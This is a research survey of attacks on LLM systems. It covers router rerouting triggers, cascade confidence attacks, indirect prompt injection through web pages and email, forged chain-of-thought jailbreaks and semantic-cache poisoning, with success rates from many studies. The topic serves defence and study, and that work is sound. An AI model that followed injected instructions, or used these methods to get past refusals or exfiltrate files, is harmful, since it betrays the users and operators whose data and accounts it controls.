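Matrix factorisation is the exception. Every downward attack on it moved more than half of the strong-bound queries on every benchmark, while upward attacks on multiple-choice questions moved fewer than 70% of the weak-bound ones. This fits the earlier finding that this router tends to give short English sentences low scores. Zhang and colleagues suspect that difficult queries are easier to push down, because the maths problems had the highest thresholds on nearly every router and were the most vulnerable. A high threshold is enough to explain that, since a score pulled towards the middle will fall below it.

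Even the matrix-factorisation router readily sends queries to the stronger model if added words suggest mathematics or programming. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) added keywords from those subjects to queries about writing, science and role-play that would have gone to the weak model. On average, 98% of the routing decisions changed. They also gave the router one-step sums and beginners' programming exercises, chosen because a weak model could answer them as well as GPT-4o, and the router sent all of them to GPT-4o. Its decisions apparently depended on subject and very little on difficulty. A user who mentions code in a request for a poem may therefore get the expensive model unintentionally.

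### The gap between two models' refusals

The formula for mixed results also shows what decides the size of the safety harm:

rise in harmful answers ≈ (rise in w) × (weak model's harmful-answer rate − strong model's harmful-answer rate)

The attack on the matrix factorisation router raised w, the share of harmful prompts sent to Mixtral, by 46.2 percentage points. Mixtral's rate of harmful answers was 65.6 points higher than GPT-4o's. The product of these figures is 30.3 points, close to the measured rise of 30.6 points in harmful answers. If Mixtral had refused as often as GPT-4o, sending it every harmful prompt would not have increased the rate of harmful answers. If the two models gave harmful answers 6% and 2% of the time, the same attack would add less than two points.

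Mixtral-8x7B dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, so the jump from 42.8% to 73.4% is not a forecast for a pair of models in use today. An operator can estimate the worst that rerouting can do by running the same harmful prompts through both of its own models and taking the difference. A small model from the same developer as the large one may have had similar safety training, which would make the gap narrow. The gap could be very wide between a commercial model and an open one that somebody has fine-tuned.

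The safety gap between the weak and strong models also depends on how the request is worded. In tests by Kassem and colleagues, the weak model, Mistral-7B, complied with every harmful request. GPT-4o complied with no plain requests and none with a scrambled suffix tuned to defeat refusals, but it complied with 60% of those reworded with persuasive techniques. The gap was therefore 100 points for plain requests but only 40 for persuasive ones, because an attacker with a good enough jailbreak can get harmful answers from the strong model too.

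Some jailbreaks are hard to combine with a rerouting trigger. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, plain requests and short, readable jailbreaks were the easiest to reroute. Long templates and scrambled suffixes were harder, possibly because they outweigh the trigger's effect. On the similarity-weighted router and the BERT classifier, the trigger had almost no effect on the routing of one jailbreak method, which wraps the request in stories within stories.

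### Harmful requests with no attack on the router

Some routers send harmful requests to the weak model even when no attacker has added a trigger. Kassem and colleagues gave 50 plain harmful requests to three of the RouteLLM routers at their default thresholds. The matrix-factorisation router sent 4% to the strong model, the BERT classifier 8% and the LLM scorer 48%, while random routing would have sent half. Mistral-7B complied with everything and GPT-4o refused all the plain requests, so a system built on the matrix-factorisation router would have answered about 96% of them. Adding a trigger could have raised that share by only about four percentage points.

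Zhang and colleagues' starting point of about 43% looks lower because they calibrated the thresholds on the harmful prompts, which forces an even split. The matrix factorisation router's threshold was 0.10 for harmful prompts, compared with 0.16 for open-ended questions and about 0.25 for the other two sets. If an operator had calibrated it on any of the ordinary question sets, it would have sent more than half of the harmful prompts to Mixtral even without an attack. The BERT classifier's thresholds differ in the same direction. But the LLM scorer's threshold was higher for harmful prompts than for open-ended questions, which fits its more even split in the other study. Two teams using different harmful prompts thus found the same ordering of routers.

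The training votes are probably the cause, though Kassem and colleagues are inconsistent about how. They report that nearly all the harmful requests sent to the weak model closely resembled training examples, which they call a potential backdoor, but elsewhere they say that the training data for harmful requests mostly favours the strong model. The problem could have arisen without anyone planting a backdoor, because a router trained on votes learns which answers visitors preferred, and visitors who ask for something harmful may well prefer the model that provides it. Most harmful requests are also short and simply worded, like easy questions.

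Commercial routers varied too. Amazon's Bedrock service offered one router that chose between two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and another that chose between Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Llama router sent 69% of the harmful requests to the larger model, while the Claude router sent 10% to Sonnet. The study did not measure how often these models complied, so the Claude router's low rate might be harmless. It would matter only if Haiku refused much less often than Sonnet.

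### The claim about GPT-5's router

In August 2025, less than two weeks after the release of GPT-5, the security vendor Adversa AI announced that it had bypassed ChatGPT's safety measures. Its post, *PROMISQROUTE*, describes starting a known jailbreak prompt with a short request for a quick, casual reply without much analysis. The request was meant to make ChatGPT's router treat the query as easy and send it to a smaller model with weaker safety training.

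The evidence is a handful of screenshots. In the main demonstration, ChatGPT in its default mode refused a long jailbreak, but complied very quickly when the opening was added. With the "thinking" model manually selected, it refused after almost a minute. Adversa AI took the speed of the first answer as proof that a much smaller model had produced it. But Adversa AI concedes in the post that, in an earlier test, there was no guarantee that the requested model, GPT-4o, had answered. Some of the earlier jailbreaks had also worked without any special opening.

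The screenshots don't rule out a simpler explanation. The same model may have followed the instruction to answer fast and skip the analysis, and so reasoned less, answered sooner and refused less carefully, with no change of route. Sending the opening and the jailbreak to a single fixed model would have tested this, and repeating each prompt many times would have shown whether the refusals were stable. The post reports neither test, gives no success rate and includes no reply from OpenAI. Its estimate that routing saves OpenAI $1.86 billion a year is based on guessed traffic shares and a chart that the post says not to trust fully. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless cite both the hijacking and the savings in their introduction, and present the hijacking as an established incident.

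ChatGPT now does much less automatic routing. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped switching users on the free and cheap Go plans to a reasoning model when their questions seemed to need one, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder reported that a later redesign made the old automatic mode an option in a configuration menu. By late November 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers on the web chose the amount of thinking themselves, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

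ChatGPT still does some routing. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, a setting lets ChatGPT add reasoning by itself while the fast "Instant" mode is selected. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, Instant no longer switches to reasoning by itself unless the workspace is configured for specialised medical routing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, but older models may still reroute requests for safety or personal finance. ChatGPT can also fall back to another model when a subscriber reaches a usage limit.

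A user who can pick the fast mode from a menu doesn't need to trick a router into choosing it, so any protection against harmful requests has to work in that mode. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6, the family that serves free users, has protections trained into the model as well as real-time checks and monitoring, but the help page gives no refusal rates to compare with those of the larger models.

### Attacks on a cascade's confidence

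A cascade asks the weak model first and passes the query on only if that answer looks inadequate. If c is the weak model's confidence and γ is a threshold:

answer given = weak model's answer if c ≥ γ; strong model's answer if c < γ

The operator sets γ, like a router's threshold, so that a chosen share of ordinary queries goes on to the strong model, say the 10% on which the weak model's confidence is lowest. To get the strong model's answers at the operator's expense, an attacker has to lower the weak model's confidence while keeping the question easy enough to answer.

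Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *FORCED DEFERRAL*, did this to cascades that answer questions about images. Their attack shrinks the picture slightly and surrounds it with a patterned border, which is 16 pixels wide on a 448 by 448 picture and takes up about 14% of the area. The attacker computes the border once, using the internal scores of the weak model or a related one, and can then put it around any picture.

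The attacker doesn't need to know how the cascade measures confidence. Before writing each token, a language model gives every candidate token a raw score z, which softmax turns into a probability. The attack trains the border to bring the model's probabilities close to softmax(z/T), where z comes from the clean picture and T is usually 3. For example, if three candidate tokens have raw scores of 6, 3 and 0, their normal probabilities are 95%, 5% and 0.2%. Dividing the scores by 3 changes these to 67%, 24% and 9%. The same token is still the most likely, but any sensible measure of confidence will be lower.

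Liu and colleagues tried three such measures. For the small Gemma 4 model on a set of university-level questions, the border cut the probability of the chosen answer from 0.87 to 0.04, the typical probability of all the tokens in the reply from 0.86 to 0.49, and the overlap in wording between five replies to the same question from 0.55 to 0.30. Nearly every query then went to the strong model, even where the operator had meant to send only a small share there. The operator paid for both models each time, which cost more than using the strong one alone.

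The attacker also got better answers. In a cascade set to pass 10% of queries to the strong model, accuracy rose from 74% to 90% on a general picture quiz and from 40% to 55% on the university-level questions. Blurring the picture barely changed how many queries were passed on. A written instruction telling the weak model to argue against its own first choice increased the number only moderately, so tuning the input against the score worked better than instructing the model, as it did with routers. When the researchers trained the border to make all tokens equally likely, instead of flattening the existing preferences, accuracy on the picture quiz was only 73%.

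They also tested whether cleaning the picture would help. Reducing the number of colours had little effect, and adding noise weakened the attack only when the cascade was set to pass on few queries. JPEG compression worked best but did not restore normal routing. All the tests used multiple-choice questions and cascades built in the laboratory, and the attacks were not designed to survive these cleaning steps.

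Text cascades often use a separate small model, called a decision module, to read the question and the weak model's answer and decide whether to pass the question to a stronger model. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked the weak model and the decision module together with a suffix that alternates between pieces that make the weak model answer wrongly and pieces that influence the decision module. Because extra tokens can accidentally correct the wrong answer, the search for the second kind of piece favors versions that leave it in place. The attacker also chooses p, the fraction of wrongly answered queries that should continue to the strong model. At p = 0 the wrong answers stop at the weak model and reach the user, while at p = 1 the attack tries to send all of these queries to the strong model.

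These are the results for one cascade that classified news headlines:

| Attack | Accuracy | Average token cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 13.4 |
| p = 0 | 23% | 7.3 |
| p = 0.6 | 50% | 18.3 |
| p = 1 | 63% | 22.5 |

Across all the two-stage cascades tested, accuracy fell by as much as 84.6% of its original value, token cost rose by up to 148.9% and running time by up to 108.9%. These maxima come from opposite settings and cannot occur together. At p = 0, the headline cascade lost accuracy but cost less, because the strong model ran less often. Intermediate settings raised cost and lowered accuracy at the same time.

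Sun and colleagues also give a formula for how much worse a two-stage cascade does than its strong model alone:

extra errors = (share of queries that stop early) × (weak model's error rate on them − strong model's error rate on them)

The formula for lost quality has the same form as the one for safety harm, with errors in place of harmful answers, and an attack can increase either factor. In one cascade, an adversarial suffix reduced overall accuracy from 78% to 21%. The weak model's accuracy fell from 48% to 16% and the decision module's from 86.5% to 18%, while the strong model still answered 63% of the same altered queries correctly. Before the attack, the cascade was slightly more accurate than its strong model alone, which scored 76%. This is an exception to Sun and colleagues' conclusion that a cascade is generally less accurate than its strongest model even without an attack. Their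 conclusion depends on the strong model being better on the queries that never reach it.

A cascade gives an attacker seeking harmful answers an advantage that a router does not, because it sends every request to the weak model. The attacker only has to get a harmful answer from that model and make the decision module accept it. Sun and colleagues report that their attack raised jailbreak success rates by up to 81.4%.

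The strongest results require full access to the cascade's models. Suffixes tuned on one cascade and used unchanged on others had less effect, but still reduced accuracy from 91–94% to about 75% on three cascades of commercial models. The cost of running these cascades also fell, in one case from $0.52 to $0.44.

Filters recovered part of the lost accuracy. On the headline cascade at p = 0, where accuracy had dropped to 23%, removing passages that a language model rated as improbable raised it to 42%, and removing abnormal patterns with handwritten rules raised it to 50%. Adding random noise to the suffix's embeddings raised it only to 29%. Stricter filters stopped more attacks but interfered with more harmless queries. The most aggressive filter, which targeted text with unusually few characters per token, stopped about 79% of the attacks and interfered with 46% of harmless queries. At their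 strictest, the handwritten rules stopped about a quarter of the attacks and interfered with only 6.5% of harmless queries.

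## How injected instructions take control of an agent

Once a router has picked a model, an attacker no longer needs to change the router's score. Developers intend an agent to treat the emails, web pages and files it reads as information, but the model sometimes follows instructions in them, using whatever tools the user has connected.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model without special training only continues text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains where roles came from with the example of an early model that might reply "What is 2+2?" to "What is 1+1?". People got answers by typing "User" before the question and "Assistant" after it, which made an answer the most likely text to come next. Developers later turned these role labels into formal tags, which the application's software inserts and users cannot control.

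Agents now commonly use five roles for text: the operator's system prompt, the user's messages, the model's private reasoning, its replies, and tool results. Tags mark the role of each piece of text and are supposed to determine its authority. The system prompt takes priority over the user's messages, and the model should act on its own reasoning. It should use tool results as information but never follow instructions in them.

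Before the model runs, the application joins all of this into one long sequence of tokens. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that only the tags separate a user's request from the body of an email, and that the network processes both in the same way. A tag therefore influences the next token much as any other token does. Training can make that influence strong, but nothing in the network's architecture forces the model to ignore a command that appears after a tool tag.

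### From a web page to a tool call

Suppose that the office worker with three removal quotes asks an agent to read a page of customer reviews and summarise the complaints about one firm. The agent can open web pages, read the worker's files and send email. An attack could then go like this:

1. The attacker posts a review that ends with an instruction to send a certain kind of file to an outside address. The instruction may be invisible to people who view the page.
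2. The worker makes the request, and the model writes a call to the browsing tool.
3. An ordinary program fetches the page, converts it to text and adds it to the model's input between tool tags.
4. The model computes its next tokens from the whole input. If the instruction looks enough like a request from the worker, or like a necessary step in the task, the likeliest continuation is a call that carries it out.
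5. The model writes a call to open the file. The program runs it, because the call is well formed and the worker gave the agent access, and the file's contents join the input.
6. The model writes a call to the email tool, and the program sends the file from the worker's own account.
7. The model goes back to the reviews and writes the summary. The worker may notice nothing.

The attacker doesn't need to know the names of the agent's tools. Hofer and colleagues point out that the agent's input already contains descriptions of the tools and the format for calling them, so the injected text only has to steer the model towards using them.

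Commercial products have had weaknesses of this kind. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an indirect injection could make Copilot leak data without the user doing anything. Injections can also do more than leak data. Ye and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nassi and colleagues, who showed that an emailed invitation could let an attacker locate the target, extract data and switch on a boiler.

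### Role confusion

Ye and colleagues suspected that the tags fail because a model infers who wrote a passage partly from its style, not just from its tag. An attacker controls the style but not the tag. They call the resulting mistake role confusion.

To test this they needed a way to read off which role a model assigns to each token. Real conversations would not do as training material, because the tag and the style always agree in them: text with a user tag also reads like a user. So they took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in all five kinds of tag in turn. The words stayed the same and only the tag changed. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to work out the tag from the network's internal state at each token. For the model's own reasoning, often called its chain of thought or CoT, the probe gives a score:

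CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | hₜ)

Here hₜ is the internal state at token t. "Userness" and "Toolness" are the same kind of score for the user and tool roles.

They first applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and the user's messages 3%. The reasoning still scored 83% when they deleted every tag, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user tags. The probe was trained only on the effect of tags, yet it responded just as strongly to the style of the reasoning when the tags were missing or wrong.

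In the test closest to an indirect injection, Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside tool tags, as if they had come from a web page. Average Userness ranged from 76% to 88% across the four open models tested, and Toolness never went above 20%.

#### Forged reasoning

If a model gives text authority because of its style, the most useful style for an attacker to imitate is the model's own reasoning, because the model is supposed to act on its conclusions without further checks. Ye and colleagues had another language model write fake reasoning in the target model's style that justified a harmful request, then added it to the user's message. They tested 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models, with one unrefined attempt per request. The plain requests and standard jailbreaks had succeeded at most 4% of the time. With the fake reasoning, the two gpt-oss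 models and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and the three GPT-5 models complied between 17% and 52% of the time.

The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Absurd justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones 63%. Rewriting the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the target's characteristic phrasing cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. It also cut their average CoTness from 79% to 29%. The models' real reasoning averaged 68%.

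Forged reasoning also worked on agents. In 100 attacks, the researchers asked an agent to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. A fake user command alone succeeded 0–2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to 56–70%.

For ordinary injections, which contain no forged reasoning, the researchers kept the command fixed and varied only the text around it, using 212 templates. Some templates stated that the next passage came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, 2% succeeded in the group with the lowest Userness scores and 70% in the group with the highest. The researchers measured these scores from the input alone, before the model generated any text.

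#### How far the finding reaches

Role confusion alone isn't enough for an attack to succeed. The probes identified user-like text in a tool result largely as user text, yet most models ignored plain fake commands nearly every time. Ye and colleagues think the models had memorised in training that a request to upload a secrets file is a typical attack, whoever seems to be making it. If so, an attack needs both role confusion and a form that the model hasn't learned to refuse.

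Ye and colleagues write that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the network's internal states. Their measurements support a weaker claim. Tool tags had some effect, raising Toolness to between 9% and 20% on the models. A probe that responds to both tag and style shows that the two overlap along one direction in the internal state, but the model could still record the true tag elsewhere and make little use of it. That would be better for developers, because they could train the model to use information it already has.

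The probes also cover only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues attacked GPT-5 but could not probe its internals, so the explanation has only behavioural evidence for the largest commercial models. The link between Userness and success is partly a correlation, since a template that sounds more like a user may also be more persuasive for other reasons. However, Userness still predicted success among templates that declared the same role.

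### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, and the comparison explained the flaw well. It also suggests that prompt injection can be cured, since websites now rarely have SQL injection flaws. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that this suggestion is dangerous.

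Both attacks start when a developer joins trusted and untrusted text. David C's example is a recruiter's system that uses a language model to score a CV. A candidate adds a hidden instruction to approve the application, and the model may follow it.

The argument's first premise is that a database distinguishes instructions from data. The database engine carries out instructions and stores or looks up data, and SQL's strict grammar shows which is which.

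The second premise is that the engine can enforce this difference. In a parameterised query, the developer writes the command with a placeholder for the value and sends the value separately, so the command's structure is fixed before the value arrives. If someone enters a command as their surname, the database searches for a person with that surname. The developer doesn't need to recognise hostile input, because no input can become an instruction.

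The third premise is that a language model doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data. It predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that detecting attacks, marking data and training a model to favour real instructions all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. These measures can make attacks rarer, but prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

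Role tags are a grammar, and software can stop strangers from inserting real tags, much as a parameterised query keeps a value out of the command. Unlike a database, though, the model doesn't enforce the boundary that the tags mark. It has only learned to follow it, with the mixed results that Ye and colleagues measured.

Natural language is also difficult because the same sentence can be information or an instruction depending on what the user wants, and better tags would not change that. Suppose an email from the removal firm asks for a deposit by Friday. If the worker wants a summary of the email, that sentence is information. If the worker has told the agent to deal with whatever the firm needs, it is something to act on. The sentence has the same grammar and the same tag in both cases. People use agents so that they don't have to spell out every action, so an agent that never acted on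 anything in a tool result would be safe but not much use.

David C prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. If a model can't be made immune to such tricks, the operator has to limit what it is allowed to do, for example by withholding powerful tools while it reads email from strangers.

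### Whether training can supply the boundary

The argument from grammar shows that a language model can't be guaranteed to ignore injected instructions, but it doesn't show how often a well-trained model will follow them. A human assistant has no grammar for protection either, but can read out a letter full of demands without obeying any of them because the assistant understands who is in charge. A model might learn this from enough examples, although fraudsters do fool human assistants.

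In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models on an explicit hierarchy of roles, so that when two instructions conflict, the model follows the higher-ranking one. Training would show the model many inputs with misplaced instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's task.

Whether this works against new attacks depends on what the model learns. If it learns that text in a tool result has no authority, it would be protected however an attacker phrased the command. But it might learn only what attacks usually look like, and then a different kind would still work. The model would score equally well on familiar attacks in both cases, so a test that uses them can't show which it learned.

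Ye and colleagues believe that current models have mostly learned the second lesson. Forged reasoning supports their view, because it was a new kind of attack and beat models that resisted the old ones. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that training on roles can teach a model to rely on a passage's position in the input instead of its role. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) provide similar evidence in *False Floors*, which measured how often models say they have noticed an injection. An attacker who knew the target was GPT-5.4 could lower that model's rate by 19.6 percentage points by choosing among attack templates.

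A model that learns to recognize attacks by their appearance can also misjudge legitimate text. If it treats every request to upload a file as a possible attack, it will sometimes refuse a user who wants a file uploaded. A model that learns to discount text resembling its own reasoning may have to discount its real reasoning as well.

Still, a developer can add each new attack to the training data, and eventually attackers might have few new ones left to find. Ye and colleagues call this "perpetual whack-a-mole", but most computer security works this way, including the maintenance of ordinary web browsers. Other researchers are trying to build the role into each token's representation, so that the mark doesn't weaken over a long passage. This is closer to what a database does, although the model would still have to learn what the mark means.

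### How often attacks succeed

A success rate means little without the number of attempts it is based on. An attack that works once in fifty tries looks rare in a benchmark, but an attacker may be able to try fifty times.

#### AgentDojo

Much of the published evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated workplace for agents. It has 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, and 629 security tests that each combine a user's task with an attacker's goal. The attacker's text appears where a stranger's text naturally would, such as in the body of an email. After the agent finishes, a program checks whether simulated money or email has been sent, so an agent that only says it will obey doesn't count as hijacked.

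Fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark now rarely work against the best models. Bhatti and Vaddina analysed 33,119 recorded runs, covering 15 attacks and 28 configurations of models and defences. The safest configuration did what the attacker wanted in 0.21% of scenarios. The two safest configurations used the same model, one with a defensive prompt and one without. The model's developer had trained it to resist injection, so the results are good evidence that such training helps, at least against fixed attacks.

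The result also limits how much a router can reduce harm. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that even a perfect router, which always picked the safest model for a request before any injection arrived, would reduce harm by at most two percentage points compared with always using the best single model.

AgentDojo's low numbers may reflect its age more than the behavior of agents in general. The safest model Bhatti and Vaddina examined still did harm in 26% of cases in a collection of attacks released in 2026, though nearly all of those attacks came from one domain and all were aimed at stealing data.

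#### Attacks that a program improves

Hofer and colleagues replaced AgentDojo's fixed attacks with two automatic methods and tested them on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The first method, which resembles the search for router triggers, places 15 tokens on each side of a plain statement of the attacker's goal and changes them over 800 rounds to make the agent more likely to agree. The second uses GPT-5 to write injections in ordinary words. A smaller model scores the agent's response from 1 to 10, and GPT-5 then writes new versions of the best attempts.

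Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the ordinary words succeeded about 45% of the time and the tuned tokens about 24%. Against routers, the tuned tokens did better, as one would expect if routers only compute a score. Gradients didn't help the attacker in a smaller test, where random changes succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided ones about 25%.

GPT-5 was much harder to hijack, with the written injections succeeding in 4.5% to 4.7% of runs. But Hofer and colleagues tried each combination four times, and at least one attempt succeeded in about 14% of combinations for injections written for one specific task and 30% for injections meant to work on many tasks. Even a single attempt favored the attacker, because GPT-5 was also used to revise the injections and had usually done so several times after seeing how the target responded.

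The injections that fooled the small model were often written as urgent orders from an administrator. GPT-5 mostly ignored these and carried on with the user's task. The injections that worked on GPT-5 fitted in with that task instead of replacing it. This matches the argument about grammar, which would predict that an injection is hardest to reject when it looks like a normal part of the job.

The success rate depended heavily on the attacker's skill. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote the all-purpose injections, the success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and attackers can now use much stronger models, so the same test today would involve better injections but also better-trained targets.

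Attack success rates are also sometimes low because the agent can't use its tools well enough to carry out the attacker's instructions. Gemma3-4B resisted more attacks than Qwen3-4B, but it was also worse at its ordinary tasks.

#### What the developers report

Developers now publish their own injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 come from VentureBeat, and those for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic card. The figures for Claude Fable 5 come from Digital Applied (2026), those for GPT-5.6 Sol from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and those for GPT-6 Sol from Cross. All the rates in the table are for indirect injection.

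| Model (2026) | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 19 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan | 1 | 0.1% |
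| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The same scenarios | 100 | Near zero |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding, with attacks that adapt | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | OpenAI's own tests | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | OpenAI's own tests | Average per attempt | 2.87% |

These rows don't rank the companies, because each developer chose its own scenarios and attackers. The setting matters a lot, since Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one environment and failed most of the time in another. Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. On Gray Swan's scenarios, a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview, a very large improvement in about two months. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly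 more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hofer and colleagues took scrambled injections that had already worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on other companies' models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), using four versions with six runs each. The all-purpose injections succeeded 7.7% of the time on Gemini and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks tuned on Gemini would probably have done better.

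OpenAI's results also differ between the two kinds of injection. Direct attacks by GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI trained through self-play, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.01% against GPT-6 Sol. The indirect rates were 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol. If OpenAI kept its tests the same, the direct success rate fell by four-fifths between August and October, while the indirect rate fell by only a quarter. An operator who cleans only the user's query is therefore addressing the kind of attack that the model already resists better.

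If each attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after 24 attempts at GPT-6 Sol's average success rate of 2.87% per attempt. Real attempts are not independent. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, the success rate per attempt was 17.8%, which under independence would give an 86% chance of success after ten attempts and near certainty after 200. The measured figure after 200 was 78.6%, presumably because every attempt failed in some scenarios, while in others an early attempt succeeded.

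An attacker can often buy access to the same product, test different versions of the injected instructions on a private account, and send the victim only the one that works.

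## Attacks on the choice of tools, documents and helper agents

Before an agent acts, some component has often chosen which documents it reads, which tools it can call or which helper agent gets the job. Some of these components compare embeddings, and others have a language model pick from a list of descriptions. An attacker can influence the choice by adding text to the query or by planting a document, tool or agent among the options. Cleaning the query can only help against text added to it.

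### Choosing by similarity

An embedding model computes a list of numbers for every token and then usually averages them into one list for the whole text, a step called mean pooling. The selector compares this list with stored ones by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if two embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Their lengths make no difference.

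Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, and that a company's help desk stored its billing route at (1, 0) and its technical route at (0, 1). A billing question of 10 tokens, each at (1, 0), has a cosine of 1 with the billing route and 0 with the technical one. Someone now adds 20 tokens at (0, 1). The average becomes:

(10 × (1, 0) + 20 × (0, 1)) / 30 = (0.33, 0.67)

This has a length of 0.75, so its cosine is 0.67 / 0.75 = 0.89 with the technical route and 0.45 with the billing route. The question goes to technical support, although all its original words are still there. Ten added tokens would have produced a tie at 0.71, and an eleventh would have sent the question to technical support, so short queries are easier to redirect than long ones.

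Real models don't average so simply, because each token's numbers also depend on its neighbours. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, treat a text's embedding as an average of its sentences' embeddings. If distance means one minus the cosine, and the text has k sentences with equal weight, they prove that:

average distance from text to its sentences = 1 − √(1 − (k − 1)/k × average distance between sentences)

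For two sentences at right angles this gives 0.29, which corresponds to the tie at 0.71, since 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. To test the idea on a real model, they joined sentences from scientific papers in groups of ten and embedded each group as a single text. The more the sentences in a group differed, the further the joined text lay from each of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Treating the embedding as an average therefore predicts the direction of the effect well, but not how many tokens an attacker needs. An attacker who searches for effective tokens, as in trigger attacks on model routers, may need far fewer than the example suggests.

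### Semantic routers

A semantic router stores example queries for each route and sends a new query to the route with the nearest examples. In an attack, the hostile text is in the query, so cleaning could in principle remove it.

Cruder routers are easy to fool. *Universe Routing* (2026) describes a router for questions that call for different kinds of reasoning. When the researchers added a phrase typical of one school of statistics to questions meant for another, routers based on weighted word counts misrouted 90% of them. A trained neural router misrouted only 4.6%, but the researchers used a fixed phrase and did not tune it to fool that router.

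Adding tuned text to a harmful request can make a router more likely to choose an agent that complies. In *Linguistic Firewall*, Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026) attacked EmbedLLM, a router that learns embeddings for queries and for the models or agents that might answer them. It chose a compliant agent for 64% of harmful requests without added text, about 70% with one tuned token and over 86% with three. Longer triggers, up to 16 tokens, did no better. The attacker had full access to the router. The gain may be smaller than these figures suggest, because another passage of the paper gives the starting rate as 70%.

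Some production systems rely on more than one comparison. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) combines several signals through Boolean rules, such as "and" and "or". An attacker has to satisfy every condition in an "and" rule but only one in an "or" rule.

### Caches that reuse an answer

A semantic cache saves the operator money by reusing answers. If a new query's embedding is similar enough to that of an earlier query, the cache returns the stored answer without running the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, showed how an attacker can use this to answer other people's questions:

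1. The attacker guesses a question that the victim is likely to ask.
2. The attacker writes a malicious prompt and searches for a suffix that brings its embedding close to that of the question, using a public embedding model.
3. The attacker sends the prompt. The model replies, and the cache stores the reply under the prompt's embedding.
4. The victim asks the ordinary question and gets the stored reply.

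The attacker can check whether the plan works by timing the replies, since cached ones arrive faster.

In tests with 50 ordinary questions on GPTCache, an open-source cache, 87% of the questions matched a planted entry when the attacker tried out suffixes on the target itself, and 83% matched when the attacker did most of the search on a surrogate. On caching services from Amazon and Microsoft, 78% to 88% matched. Without an attack, no question matched. When the attacker tuned the suffix on one embedding model and the cache used another, 50% to 87% still matched.

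The researchers also got a share-trading agent to produce and cache a reply containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another user asked about market news, the cache returned that reply and the agent sold shares from that user's account.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that this weakness is built in, because a cache has to treat similar texts as equal, whereas a secure lookup key should change completely if the text changes slightly. They also derive a minimum for the share of matches that return a wrong answer:

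wrong matches ≥ 1 − (share of queries that the stored answer fits) / (share of queries that match)

If the cached answer fits 30% of queries but 40% match it, at least a quarter of the matches are wrong. A cache that matches fewer queries than it could correctly serve saves less money, but the formula sets no minimum share of wrong matches for it, so the formula doesn't prove that every cache is open to attack.

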